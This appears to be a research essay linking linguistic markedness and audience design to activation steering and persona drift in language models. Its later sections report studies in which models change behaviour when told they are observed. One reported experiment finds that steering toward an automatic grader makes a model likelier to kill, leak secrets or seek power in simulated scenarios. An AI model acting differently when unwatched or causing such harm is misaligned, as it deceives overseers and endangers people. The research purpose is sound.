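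Bybee, who defends markedness, agrees that many linguists now use "marked" to mean little more than "unusual", but she insists that the patterns Jakobson and Greenberg found are real and need explaining. She thinks a combination of frequency, meaning and the history of each form explains them. As evidence that speakers treat one form as basic, she cites some dialects of Provençal, in which *cantét* meant "he or she sang" and the final -t was the ending for that person. Speakers came to treat the -t as part of the past tense, as if the singular had no person ending, and added a new ending to *cantét* to make *cantéten*, "they sang". Still, they may have chosen the singular as the base because of its frequency.

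Research on Italian speech sounds suggests that frequency is not the only cause. *Comparing phoneme frequency age of acquisition and loss in aphasia* found that the age at which children learn a sound was predicted both by how common the sound is and by how often patients with apraxia of speech, a disorder of planning speech movements, get it wrong. This is consistent with Haspelmath's account, which already treats difficulty of pronunciation as a separate cause.

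Another reply is that Optimality Theory, a framework in which ranked constraints select the form of a word, precisely defines a marked form as one that violates certain constraints. But according to a review on LINGUIST List, the phonologist Juliette Blevins objects that the properties in Haspelmath's list don't follow automatically from such constraints. A precise definition therefore doesn't by itself show that the rare option is also the one that disappears under neutralization. The debate continues, and *Explaining grammatical coding asymmetries* restates the case for frequency and predictability over markedness.

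### Which sense steering needs

Only two of the twelve senses of markedness seem necessary for predictions about steering. One is rarity. If the unsteered model almost never produces a behavior, an intervention has to raise its probability a lot, which is a reason to expect that the intervention must be stronger. The other is what Haspelmath would call default distribution, where one form appears under stated conditions and the other appears everywhere else. A default persona is a default in this sense. Both senses can be described without the word "markedness", and neither implies that a model will return to its default persona when a prompt is only partly effective.

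The theory adds something only if the properties go together in models as they often do in languages. Rare behaviors would then also need special conditions, carry extra meaning and revert to the default under pressure. This might be false, and an experiment could test whether rarity alone explains the results. It would compare two behaviors that the unsteered model produces equally rarely, such as speaking as the king and giving a correct, polite explanation of an obscure knot, which is fully in character for an assistant. If both behaviors need about the same force and are equally stable, rarity is a sufficient explanation. If speaking as the king is harder to produce or less stable, distance from the persona also matters.

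### Frequency in which text?

Greenberg could count singulars and plurals in a book, but it's less obvious what to count for a language model. The assistant's orderly, polite register is common in post-training, while most pretraining text comes from people writing for other purposes. Across all the text a model has learned from, the assistant's register may well be rarer than that of news stories or forum arguments, which would make the default persona marked.

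Phonologists handle a similar problem by making markedness depend on context. *Current Approaches to Phonological Theory* gives the example of voicing, which is marked in consonants such as d but unmarked in vowels. The assistant's register could likewise be unmarked after a user's message in a chat and marked in the middle of a novel. This preserves the analogy but narrows the prediction. If an experimenter removes the chat formatting and has the model continue a forum thread, distance from the assistant should no longer predict how hard a character is to produce. If it still does, the default persona is more than an expectation about chats.

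### When the marked option becomes ordinary

The unmarked option can also change over time. In one of Horn's examples, speakers of Tenejapa Tzeltal, a Mayan language in Mexico, used the word *čih* for deer before the Spanish conquest. When sheep arrived, they called them "cotton deer". As sheep became more familiar, *čih* came to mean sheep, and deer are now called "wild sheep". Linguists call this markedness reversal. Haspelmath repeats an example from outside language, in which a bathing suit is ordinary on most beaches but stands out on a nudist beach.

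A role-play site could have the same effect on an assistant's style. Its visitors come to talk to pirates and kings, so a reply that begins "I'm an AI assistant" would surprise them, and they would look for a reason, such as a safety filter. The reversal may not hold for the model, however. If the site only adds a character prompt to an ordinary assistant, the model's weights are unchanged, and its default may still be the assistant. The visitors and the model would then have different unmarked options, as bilingual speakers in one conversation sometimes do. If the site has fine-tuned the model on a large amount of role-play, the model's default may have changed too.

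An experimenter could weaken the character prompt on both versions of the site. If only the fine-tuned model stays in character, training has determined the default. If both models stay in character, the immediate setting can be enough to reverse the default.

An expectation can reverse without any change in frequency. Wurzel's *On Markedness* opens with part of a 1930 letter from Jakobson to Trubetzkoy. The letter describes Soviet secret police who assumed that everyone was an enemy unless proven otherwise, so loyalty became the marked case. Haspelmath considers reversals like this irrelevant to language. They may be more relevant to language models, because a system prompt can specify what is normal without providing thousands of examples.

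### Steering toward slang in nine languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing these ideas. In *A Universal Vibe?*, they studied whether Gemma-2-9B-IT, a post-trained model from Google, represents informality the same way across languages. They collected 8,621 examples of words that have both a literal and a slang meaning in English, Hebrew or Russian. For instance, "fire" appears in a sentence about a fire in London and in one that calls a movie "straight fire". Because the word is the same in both, the model has to detect the slang from context.

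The researchers ran the activations at each of these words through a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. For each feature, they subtracted how often it was active on literal uses from how often it was active on slang uses. They listed the 100 features with the largest differences in each language. At the deeper of the two layers they analyzed, ten features appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was less than one feature and the maximum was seven.

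They averaged the directions of these ten features into a steering vector and added it at strengths from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal) while the model completed phrases such as "In my opinion, the movie was". GPT-4o-mini scored the completions from 0 for very informal to 1 for very formal. Formality fell as strength increased in all nine languages tested, including six that were not used to build the vector. In those six, the average score fell from 0.548 at the formal end to 0.245 at the informal end. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlation 0.62), but vectors made from random features had almost no effect on formality in English and German.

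If formality were the unmarked option, the simplest prediction would be that steering toward informality takes more force. Kialy and colleagues found the opposite. In an additional test in English, the unsteered score was about 0.42. A push of 150 toward formality raised it by about 0.20, and an equal push toward informality lowered it by about 0.25. The gap was larger in German, where the changes were 0.17 and 0.28. But the unsteered completions were already in the middle of the scale, and five of the 20 opening phrases were informal, such as "Yo, that party was". The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to move a model away from the formal register it uses when it answers a user's question.

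The claim about fragility has some support. The researchers tracked perplexity, a version of average surprisal that tends to rise when text becomes incoherent. It stayed low down to −150 on the formal side but rose sharply above 100 on the informal side. Informal language may have been easier to reach but also easier to push into nonsense. The difference could also arise because adding a set of features and subtracting it are not equivalent operations for the model, whichever style is the default.

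The results also bear on whether marked options carry extra meaning. With strong informal steering, the completions about the movie became enthusiastic as well as casual, with phrases like "so good" in English and "really fun" in Hebrew. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that their features may capture emotion and social attitude along with register, and they doubt that these can be fully separated. The enthusiasm could be an extra meaning the model associates with slang, or could come from the slang examples used to build the vector, since many slang words express approval.

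About 10% of the completions switched to another language, usually English. This looks like neutralization, with the model falling back on its most ordinary language when steering disturbs it. If the switches were random, they would not nearly all be to English.

Other details suggest that the vector itself encoded English. Switches were more common with informal steering than with formal steering, whereas a general disturbance should cause them in both directions. The two strongest features in the vector promote English words such as "dudes" and "vibes". Even a feature that distinguished slang in Hebrew and Russian, but not in English, promoted "crazy" and "gonna". In German neutralization, the contrast between d and t disappears at the end of a syllable without anything t-like being added, whereas this vector probably pushed the model toward English words directly. The German rule also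 applies regularly, while about 90% of the steered completions stayed in the right language.

A bias in the data is therefore the better explanation, although it isn't entirely separate from markedness. On Haspelmath's view, English would be the model's ordinary language because the training text contains so much of it. It is still unclear whether English appears when nothing pushes toward it. Researchers could steer the model in Amharic or Georgian with random vectors of the same length and count how often it switches languages. Kialy and colleagues used random vectors only in English and German and measured only formality. If random vectors also produced mostly English, that would be much better evidence that a model returns to its unmarked option when the context is weak.

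## Audience design and what it predicts

Markedness can explain why a style that is ordinary in a courtroom is strange in a kitchen. Audience design is the theory that speakers choose their style mainly in response to who is listening. If something similar is true of AI assistants, how strongly a model must be steered away from its default persona should depend on what the user's messages call for, as well as on how far the target persona is from the default.

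### One newsreader, two stations

The theory came out of research on radio news in New Zealand. The public broadcaster ran two stations, YA and ZB, from the same studios with the same newsreaders. YA, the national station, had a higher-status audience than ZB, a local one. The sociolinguist Allan Bell counted how often newsreaders voiced the t in words like "writer" so that it sounded like "rider", a pronunciation New Zealanders associate with informality and with Americans. *Language style as audience design* (1984) compares four newsreaders, all of whom voiced the t more often on ZB. The speaker, the studio and the kind of news stayed the same, so Bell concluded that the audience was the only plausible cause.

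The leading explanation of style at the time came from William Labov, who thought that speech becomes more formal as speakers pay more attention to it. This resembles the distance hypothesis, because it treats formal speech as something that takes effort and slips when speakers are distracted. Bell found it implausible that newsreaders paid systematically less attention to their speech every time they changed stations.

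Labov's main evidence was an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, who played noise through headphones so that people couldn't hear themselves. The noise lowered one speaker's rate of standard pronunciation of the th in words like "them" by 13 percentage points, while facing away from the interviewer lowered it by only 4. For the th in words like "thing", Bell estimated that facing away mattered more. It lowered the rate by 24 points without noise and 9 points with it. The noise lowered the rate by 10 points when the speaker faced the interviewer and raised it by 5 when the speaker faced away. Bell took this as a sign that awareness of the listener matters more than attention to one's own voice. These results are weak evidence for either theory, because they come from one speaker and the two sounds support different theories.

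### Kinds of listener

Bell distinguishes four kinds of listener. The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to. An auditor is part of the conversation but isn't being addressed. An overhearer isn't part of the conversation, but the speaker knows they can hear it. An eavesdropper listens without the speaker's knowledge and so cannot affect the speaker's style. Bell expects the listener's effect on style to shrink from addressee to auditor to overhearer.

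The linguist Derek Bickerton recorded Sailor, a speaker of Hawaiian creole. When Sailor talked to Bickerton instead of a friend, he shifted toward standard English by an average of 62 percentage points on three grammatical features. When Bickerton only joined a group of Sailor's friends, the shift was 29 points. A Swedish study found average shifts of 28 points with a stranger as addressee and 12 with a stranger as auditor. Bell suggests that each step outward, from addressee to auditor to overhearer, might halve the effect, but calls this "pure supposition" because there were no figures for overhearers.

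Speakers rarely match even their addressees fully. Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency talking with clients of different social classes. By Bell's calculation, her pronunciation moved about 55% of the way toward that of clients from classes below her own. With clients from higher classes, her shifts were small and inconsistent, and half of them moved away from the clients' pronunciation.

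In a chat with an AI assistant, the user is the addressee. If the model is told that someone else will read the transcript, that person is more like an auditor. An experimenter could tell a model that the user is a seven-year-old, that a seven-year-old is reading along with the user, or that one is playing in the same room. If models follow Bell's ranking, their vocabulary should be simplest in the first case and closest to normal in the last.

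### The style axiom

Bell's style axiom is that variation within one person's speech derives from and echoes the variation between people. Speakers can sound more like a banker or a docker only because bankers and dockers already speak differently. The variation within one person's speech is also smaller than the variation between people. If the highest and lowest social classes differ by 75 percentage points in how often they use some pronunciation, one class's shift between casual and formal speech might be 50 points, and it should not exceed 75.

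Bell checked about 150 pronunciations and grammatical features and found few exceptions. The clearest were in Tehran Persian, where social groups differed by at most 17 points on one vowel but speakers' own styles differed by 94. Bell suggests that elaborate courtesy in Iran encourages extreme shifts, and that reading aloud, one of the styles compared, may be a separate kind of speech there.

A language model has learned from millions of writers and can imitate many of them, so it is more like a community than a single speaker, and it isn't obvious how to apply the axiom to it. The default persona is a better counterpart to a single speaker. The axiom would then predict that the default persona's replies vary less from one user to another than human writing varies from one author to another. This would limit how much the audience alone can change the model's replies. The limit would not apply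 when a system prompt asks for a cruel king, because the king is another speaker from the same community.

### Responding and initiating

A newsreader who speaks more formally on YA is responding to an audience. Speakers can also change their style to alter the situation, which Bell calls initiative. In the Norwegian village of Hemnesberget, for example, people chatting in the local dialect sometimes switched briefly to standard Norwegian to clinch an argument. This worked because villagers normally used the standard language with outsiders and in official matters. Bell describes initiative as the marked case, and it is much like the language switching that Myers-Scotton's bilinguals use to renegotiate a relationship.

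In most initiative shifts, people speak as if to a group that isn't there. Bell calls this absent group the referee and calls the practice referee design. Jenny Cheshire recorded schoolboys in Reading, England, most of whom used more standard grammar with a teacher than with their friends. One boy who hated school did not shift on an important feature. Another, who had just come back from months of truancy, used far more nonstandard forms with the teacher than he otherwise did. According to Bell, both boys were speaking for the benefit of their absent friends.

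### How long an initiated shift lasts

Bell thinks most initiated shifts are short-lived because of how listeners respond. If the listener answers in the new style, it becomes the norm for the conversation and no longer counts as an initiated shift. Otherwise, the speaker usually gives up or the conversation ends. Bell compares the awkward state in between to a stock situation in the theater, where one character keeps talking intimately while the other stays formal. The schoolboys could keep up their defiance because they weren't free to leave.

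Some shifts toward an absent group last for generations, however. New Zealand broadcasters long read the news in an accent close to the BBC's prestige accent, and British pop singers adopted American pronunciations. German-speaking Swiss use standard German in formal settings, although nobody there speaks it natively. These shifts persist because speakers and listeners agree that the distant variety suits the occasion.

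Distance affects how accurately speakers imitate a group. Those who rarely hear the group get little feedback, so they pick up a few obvious features and often overdo them. British singers made many such mistakes, but their British fans didn't know the imitated speech well enough to notice.

On this account, the distance hypothesis combines two kinds of fragility that have different causes. A model may imitate a character poorly because the character is far from its default persona, but how long the model stays in character depends on whether the user plays along. A model playing a cruel king would keep up the role while the user treated it as a king and drop it when the user ignored the act. The same would be true of a consultant, a role much closer to the default. Distance might not predict accuracy either, since a model's training data includes many portrayals of kings.

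Bell says there is little hard evidence on brief shifts toward outside groups in conversation, and he lists how long an initiated shift can last as a question for future research. His remarks on stability are therefore a hypothesis to test on models and can't count as support for the claim about fragility.

### Tests and criticism

In 1994, John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox tested Bell's predictions by studying how one African American teenager's style changed between interviews. Bell reports in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics* that they found strong effects of both audience and topic. The effect of audience supports the theory, but the effect of topic is harder to interpret. Bell had argued that topic affects style because speakers associate topics with certain listeners, so people discuss education somewhat as they would talk to a teacher. He now calls this one of the theory's more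 tentative proposals and says there is evidence on both sides.

In a 2007 book, Coupland made a more general critique, which Bell summarizes as eight objections. One is that, in the case of the newsreaders, ruling out the other factors Bell could think of doesn't prove that the audience was the cause. Another is that Bell describes style as both "for" the audience and "in response to" it, which are different. A comedian may write jokes for an audience before it arrives, but a reply to a heckler is an unplanned response. Coupland also thinks the theory exaggerates the listener's role and leaves speakers too little freedom. Bell accepts some of the objections but doesn't specify which.

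Bell had already shifted his emphasis. In *Styling the other to define the self* (1999), a study of New Zealand television advertisements, he treats responding and initiating as a case of the tension between social structure and individual agency. A 2001 chapter then gave initiative more prominence. In *A Brief History of Style, and its Contribution to 21st-century Sociolinguistic Theory*, Bell (2016) attributes that chapter to a general turn toward speakers' agency in the 1990s and argues that a good theory needs both sides. This makes predictions harder, because a single shift may be partly a response and partly an initiative. In experiments with models, it is safer to rate how strongly each message invites a behavior than to sort messages into inviting and uninviting ones.

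### Where speakers start from

Bell's theory describes the style speakers end up with, and psychologists have argued about how speakers arrive at that style. One view is that they start from their own perspective and then correct it for the listener, which takes effort. The other is that they consider the listener's perspective from the start, along with everything else they know.

In 1996, William Horton and Boaz Keysar had people describe shapes on a screen to a listener. A speaker might see a circle next to a larger circle and be told either that the listener could see both or that only the speaker could see the larger one. The description "the small circle" helps only if the listener can see the larger circle too. Speakers with plenty of time used such comparisons more often when the listener could see both shapes. When they had to start speaking quickly, the difference disappeared. Horton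 and Keysar concluded that speakers plan from their own point of view and correct the plan afterward if they have time.

Nicholas Epley and colleagues later extended this idea to perspective-taking in general. They proposed that people adjust away from their own view in steps and stop once the result seems plausible, which is often too soon. In their experiments, people stayed closer to their own view under time pressure and moved further from it when rewarded for accuracy.

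Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell found evidence for the other view in 2003. They tracked people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions about a set of objects, one of which the speaker didn't know about. When an instruction fit both that object and an identical one the speaker knew about, people were more likely from the earliest moments to look at the one the speaker knew about, though the other still distracted them. Both results could be right, because this experiment tested listeners while Horton and Keysar's tested speakers.

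The view that people start from themselves closely resembles the distance hypothesis. A model would start from its default persona and tend to adjust too little for an audience that calls for something far from it. It should then stay closer to its default when it can't reason before answering than when it can. If the other view describes models better, even the first few words of a reply should fit the audience, with or without reasoning. Answering without reasoning is only loosely comparable to people speaking under time pressure, because a model always processes the user's whole message before it writes anything.

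### The prediction for models

Audience design implies that a shift the audience invites should need less force than an equally distant shift it doesn't invite. Suppose a researcher measures positions along the Assistant Axis. If the steering vector points along the same axis and effects simply add up, the push it has to supply is

F = D − I

where D is the distance from the default to the target and I is how far the user's message moves the model toward the target on its own. Say the king is 3 units from the default. A user who writes "Your Majesty, I beg you for grain" might move the model 1 unit, which leaves 2 for the vector. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet moves it 0 units, so the vector has to supply all 3. A user who writes "Please be serious, my son is ill" might push the model 1 unit back toward the assistant, and the vector would have to supply 4.

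The prediction is true by definition if the user's message asks for the behavior, since the message is then a prompt that supplies the missing force. The prediction is more interesting if a message can move the model substantially without requesting or describing the behavior, just by making it a natural way to answer. If such messages always have a tiny I, audience design adds nothing useful to a measurement of distance. If I is large, a researcher who measures only D will wrongly expect some distant behaviors to be hard to produce.

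To test this properly, researchers would take two behaviors at the same distance from the default, write messages that invite one but not the other, and find the smallest steering strength that produces each. They would then repeat the test with messages that invite only the other behavior, because one behavior might be easier for the model regardless of who is asking.

### Drift in four kinds of conversation

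Lu and colleagues did not run this test, but they did measure persona drift, which is how far a model moves when nobody steers it or assigns it a character. They gave Gemma, Qwen and Llama no system prompt and had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users who wanted help with code, help with writing, emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. Each kind of conversation had five invented users with 20 topics apiece, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The researchers tracked the position of each reply on the Assistant Axis.

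The models drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the assistant's normal range. They moved much further toward the role-playing end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. The distance matters for safety because harmful answers are more common far from the assistant end.

The researchers then converted each of about 15,000 user messages per model into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used a regression to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply.

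Technical questions, practical how-to questions, and requests for edits or checklists kept the model near its default. Demands that it reflect on its own nature or describe its experiences moved it away, as did emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular author's voice. Editing and writing in an author's voice are both writing tasks, so the kind of conversation alone doesn't determine how far the model is from its default.

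These results fit the prediction in one respect. The models moved a considerable distance at a steering strength of zero, so the variable I in the formula can be large. Some messages are close to instructions, though. One user complains that the model is "still hedging", which amounts to telling it to stop. Emotional disclosure is better evidence. In one example, a user describes a pottery class where their hands shook badly, without asking the model to be anyone else.

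The experiment didn't include an equally distant behavior that the users did not invite, so it can't show that uninvited shifts need more force. It also changed audience and topic together, since the distressed user talked about distress and the programmer talked about code. To separate the two, researchers could have the distressed user ask about a spreadsheet and the programmer ask in a matter-of-fact way how grief works. If only the topic mattered, that would count against Bell's theory. Convergence means moving toward the user's style, and a model can move away from the assistant persona without doing that. Detecting convergence would require comparing the model's style with the user's.

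The two R² figures don't quite establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. If replies about code lie around 10 on the axis and replies to a distressed user around 4, the message predicts the position well, partly because it reveals the kind of conversation. But within a conversation, each message resembles the one before it, so the position barely changes apart from random variation that no message could predict. The second figure would therefore be low even if the previous position mattered too. A regression that included both the latest message and the previous position would test the conclusion more directly.

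If Lu and colleagues are right, a model that has drifted during a conversation about loneliness should return to near its default persona as soon as the user asks for a packing list. It should leave the default just as quickly if a request for a packing list turns into a confession. The default would then be no more stable than the drifted state, and each would last as long as the messages that support it. This is close to Bell's idea that the other party decides how long a style lasts. Switching topics halfway through a conversation would test this prediction.

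### Debates with and without an observer

Bell's auditors and overhearers have a counterpart in experiments that tell a model who is watching. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious. They ran 100 debates of ten rounds each, divided equally among five conditions. The system prompt told the models one of the following:

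- University researchers were observing and evaluating them.
- Someone unspecified was observing and evaluating them.
- An automated AI system was evaluating them, with no humans watching.
- Nobody was observing them.
- University researchers were their audience but were not monitoring or evaluating them.

The main measure was the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that between the first and last rounds, the ratio rose by 24.9% with university researchers evaluating, 24.2% with an unspecified evaluator, 22.2% with an AI evaluator, 20.6% with no observer and 17.7% with a passive audience. Messages were longest for the passive audience, averaging 1,239 characters, compared with 1,198 to 1,208 in the other conditions.

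They interpret this as evidence that models adapt their register to an observer and respond more strongly to human evaluators than to automated ones. The differences in vocabulary are too uncertain to support the claim about human evaluators. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between evaluation by university researchers and the passive audience, so the AI evaluator did not differ significantly from any other condition. The paper also describes the AI evaluator condition inconsistently, as an automated evaluator in one place and as a rewording of the unobserved condition in another.

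The type-token ratio is a crude measure of register. Formal vocabulary can raise it, but so can slang or a list of animals. It also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words like "the" keep recurring. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo treat message length and vocabulary as independent effects, but the condition with the longest messages also had the smallest rise in the ratio, so length may have limited the rise. Biber's features would have been a better measure of register.

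The order of the conditions also does not fit Bell's theory as well as the paper suggests. Bell ranks listeners by whether the speaker knows of them, includes them and addresses them, not by whether they are evaluating the speaker. A passive audience should therefore have more effect than no audience, but on the vocabulary measure the unobserved condition fell between the passive audience and the evaluated conditions. The passive audience had the largest effect on length, but only by about 3%.

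The prompts for the monitored debates also said that the evaluation would cover ethical alignment and how the models represented their own nature. In a debate about AI consciousness, this could affect the content regardless of who was watching. The paper reports a replication in which the averages for four conditions were within half a percentage point of those in the first run. Given how much individual debates varied, two independent sets of 20 would typically differ by one or two points, so it is worth checking how independent the runs were. The safest conclusion is that a description of the audience can slightly change the length of GPT-5.2's messages.

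### Steering toward an automatic grader

Activation steering produced much larger effects in a September 2026 experiment on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts with the same task in each pair, varying whether a script would check the answer or a human would evaluate it. They made a steering vector from these pairs and applied it while the model worked on unrelated tests.

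Steering toward the automatic grader made the model more likely to kill someone or leak secrets in simulated workplace scenarios. It also made the model less agreeable and more Machiavellian in its answers to ordinary questions. Steering toward the human evaluator mostly had the opposite effects. In text adventure games, the model steered toward the automatic grader sought more power and did more physical harm, but deceived and manipulated other characters less.

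The prompts behind this apparently strong audience effect changed both the evaluator and the standard of evaluation. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the human judged how good it was. In a follow-up, another experimenter split the vector into one part for who evaluates and another for what the evaluator rewards. At a low steering strength of 0.1, steering with the original vector produced killing in 54% of runs toward the human and 88% toward the script. The part for who evaluates gave 72% in both directions, and the part for what is rewarded gave 56% and 78%. At this strength, the standard of evaluation seems to explain more of the effect on killing than the evaluator's identity does.

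At a strength of 0.3, both parts had large effects, but a random vector of the same length also changed the rate, to 54% in one direction and 36% in the other. Personality scores are better evidence that the evaluator's identity matters. The unsteered model scored 19 out of 100 for power-seeking. Steering with the part for an automatic evaluator raised the score to 42, while the random vector raised it to only 24. Steering with the part for rewarding correctness lowered it to 13.

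The original researchers also made a vector from prompts that mentioned a human grader and prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering away from the human with this vector did not make the model more harmful in the workplace scenarios. The harm therefore seems to come from what the model associates with automatic grading, not from the absence of a human reader. The model may associate automatic grading with games and tests where only the score counts.

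These effects came from activation steering, which can push a model further than any sentence about the grader would. To compare the result with persona drift, researchers would have to put the sentence in an ordinary prompt, keep the evaluation standard the same, and measure how far the model moves along the Assistant Axis.

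## How much force a change of behavior needs

The formula F = D − I assumes that each unit of steering moves a model the same distance toward its target. If some behaviors respond more strongly than others to the same amount of steering, a character far from the default persona could need less force than one close to it. To test this, researchers have to measure separately how far the model moved, how much steering they applied and what else changed. Papers on the subject use the word "steerability" for all of these.

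### Four meanings of steerability

Suppose a judge scores an assistant's sarcasm at 10 out of 100. A steering vector at a strength of 2 raises the score to 70 and, as a side effect, lowers the accuracy of the assistant's answers from 90% to 80%. The gain over baseline is 60 points, so the force per point of gain is 2/60, or one unit of strength for every 30 points. If the same strength raises politeness from 85 to 95, politeness reaches a higher level than sarcasm but needs six times as much force per point. Which trait counts as more steerable depends on whether steerability is measured by the level reached or by the force per point.

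Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured the gain from prompting in six open models. They listed one or more principles in the system prompt, such as "I like pushing people around", and then asked whether the model would say other statements about the same trait. Their index for steering toward a trait is

index = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

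Here p is the model's unsteered behavior and pₖ is its behavior with k principles. p⁺ is the behavior if every answer showed the trait, and p⁻ is the behavior if every answer showed the opposite. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If each distribution is a single number from 0 to 1, the index is the increase in that number, so a model that goes from 0.3 to 0.8 scores 0.5.

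One principle could be enough to change behavior a lot. When its system prompt included the principle "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness", Llama 3 8B answered a question about starting arguments by saying it loves to stir the pot. Without the principle, it replied that as an AI assistant it doesn't argue with people.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) defines steerability as the average increase in a model's preference for a behavior per unit of steering strength. For a question with two possible answers, the researchers measure this preference by taking the model's raw score, or logit, for the answer that shows the behavior and subtracting its logit for the other answer. They plot the average difference at several steering strengths and fit a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A steep slope means that a small increase in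 strength has a large effect, and a negative slope means that steering reduces the preference it was meant to increase. Because an average can hide opposite responses, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also measures the share of questions on which steering moves the answer the wrong way.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, capture side effects by asking models to rewrite texts and measuring more than the requested change. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treat these scores as a point in a goal space. The steering error is the distance ‖z* − ẑ‖ between the point the user asked for, z*, and the point the model reached, ẑ. They split this error into miscalibration, which is going too far or not far enough in the requested direction,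 and orthogonality, which is movement in directions nobody requested.

For example, suppose a text scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality, and a user asks the model to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on difficulty and 0.5 on formality. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Miscalibration is the missing 0.1 divided by the requested change of 0.4, or 0.25. Orthogonality is the unwanted 0.2 divided by the model's total movement of 0.36, or 0.55.

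Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing targets at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so most of its movement was typically in unwanted directions. Larger models in the same family were better calibrated, but their side effects barely shrank. When a prompt asked only for harder text, Llama also made the text more formal. Its error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to change in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite changes. Text that is both difficult and informal is unusual for any writer, so this resembles a distance effect but doesn't involve a departure from the assistant's character.

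A low side-effect score can also be misleading by itself. In a simpler test with two attributes, Llama 3.1 8B returned the text unchanged for 13.2% of prompts, which avoids every side effect but doesn't do what the user asked.

### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between a trait's baseline expression and the top of the scale. If a strong vector raises every trait to 95 out of 100, a trait that started at 5 gains 90 points and one that started at 85 gains 10. The trait further from the default persona gains more only because it started lower.

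This bias appears even if the level a trait reaches has nothing to do with its baseline. Suppose that baselines B and final levels L are unrelated across traits but vary by the same amount. The gain is L − B, and its correlation with the baseline is

corr(L − B, B) = −Var(B) / √[2Var(B) × Var(B)] = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

Plotting gain against baseline would show a strong relationship even in pure noise. This is a reason for caution about the large gains Zeng and colleagues found on traits the models don't show by default.

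Miehling and colleagues describe their index as relative to the room available, but they divide by the length of the whole scale. A model that starts at 0.9 can therefore score at most 0.1 toward a trait but up to 0.9 away from it. Some models do start near an end of the scale, as the small model Phi-3-mini almost did for openness. With one principle, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it. Resistance to steering, unequal room to move, or both could explain that difference.

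Log odds avoid the problem because they have no top or bottom. The log odds of a behavior with probability p are

log odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 1.39 at 80%, 4.60 at 99%, and −4.60 at 1%. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of each of four behaviors rises if steering adds the same amount to all four log odds.

| Probability before steering | Gain when steering adds 2 | Gain when steering adds 8 |
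|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 points | 96 points |
| 20% | 45 points | 80 points |
| 50% | 38 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 10 points |

The probability of the rarest behavior rises the least under weak steering and the most under strong steering, even though the log odds of all four behaviors shift equally. An experimenter could so find evidence for or against the distance hypothesis just by choosing the steering strength.

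### A model of steering in log odds

Experiments can test whether steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that it does, and that examples in the prompt add to the same total.

They start from Bayes' rule. Let c be the possibility that the model should answer as a psychopath, and c′ the possibility that it should not. After a prompt x, the log odds of c are

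ln[p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = ln[p(c) / p(c′)] + ln[p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The prior odds, p(c)/p(c′), reflect how likely the character was before the prompt, and their logarithm is the starting point, b. The rest is evidence from the prompt.

Suppose the prompt contains N questions that someone has already answered as a psychopath would. If each answer counted equally, the evidence would be proportional to N, but earlier studies of long prompts found that later examples add less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example adds A/nˢ, where s is between 0 and 1. The sum over N examples is approximately

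[A / (1 − s)] × N¹⁻ˢ = gNʳ

where r is 1 − s and g is A/(1 − s). If r is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

For steering, they assume that the log odds depend linearly on the activations h, so that they equal w · h plus a constant for some vector w. Adding αv to the activations gives

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The added term doesn't contain h, so the shift is the same whatever the prompt. Writing a for w · v, the complete model is

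log odds = b + aα + gNʳ

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)) converts log odds back into a probability. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, so the same change in log odds shifts the probability only a little near 0% or 100% and much more in between.

### Testing the model

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five datasets, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B between 0 and 128 answered questions as examples, steered it at strengths from −10 to 10, and recorded the probability of the answer that fits the character. They repeated each combination with 100 random sets of examples and averaged the results.

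For each dataset, they fitted the four numbers b, a, g and r to averages from 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. They left out up to three neighboring strengths at a time and predicted their results from the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98. It was about as high for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

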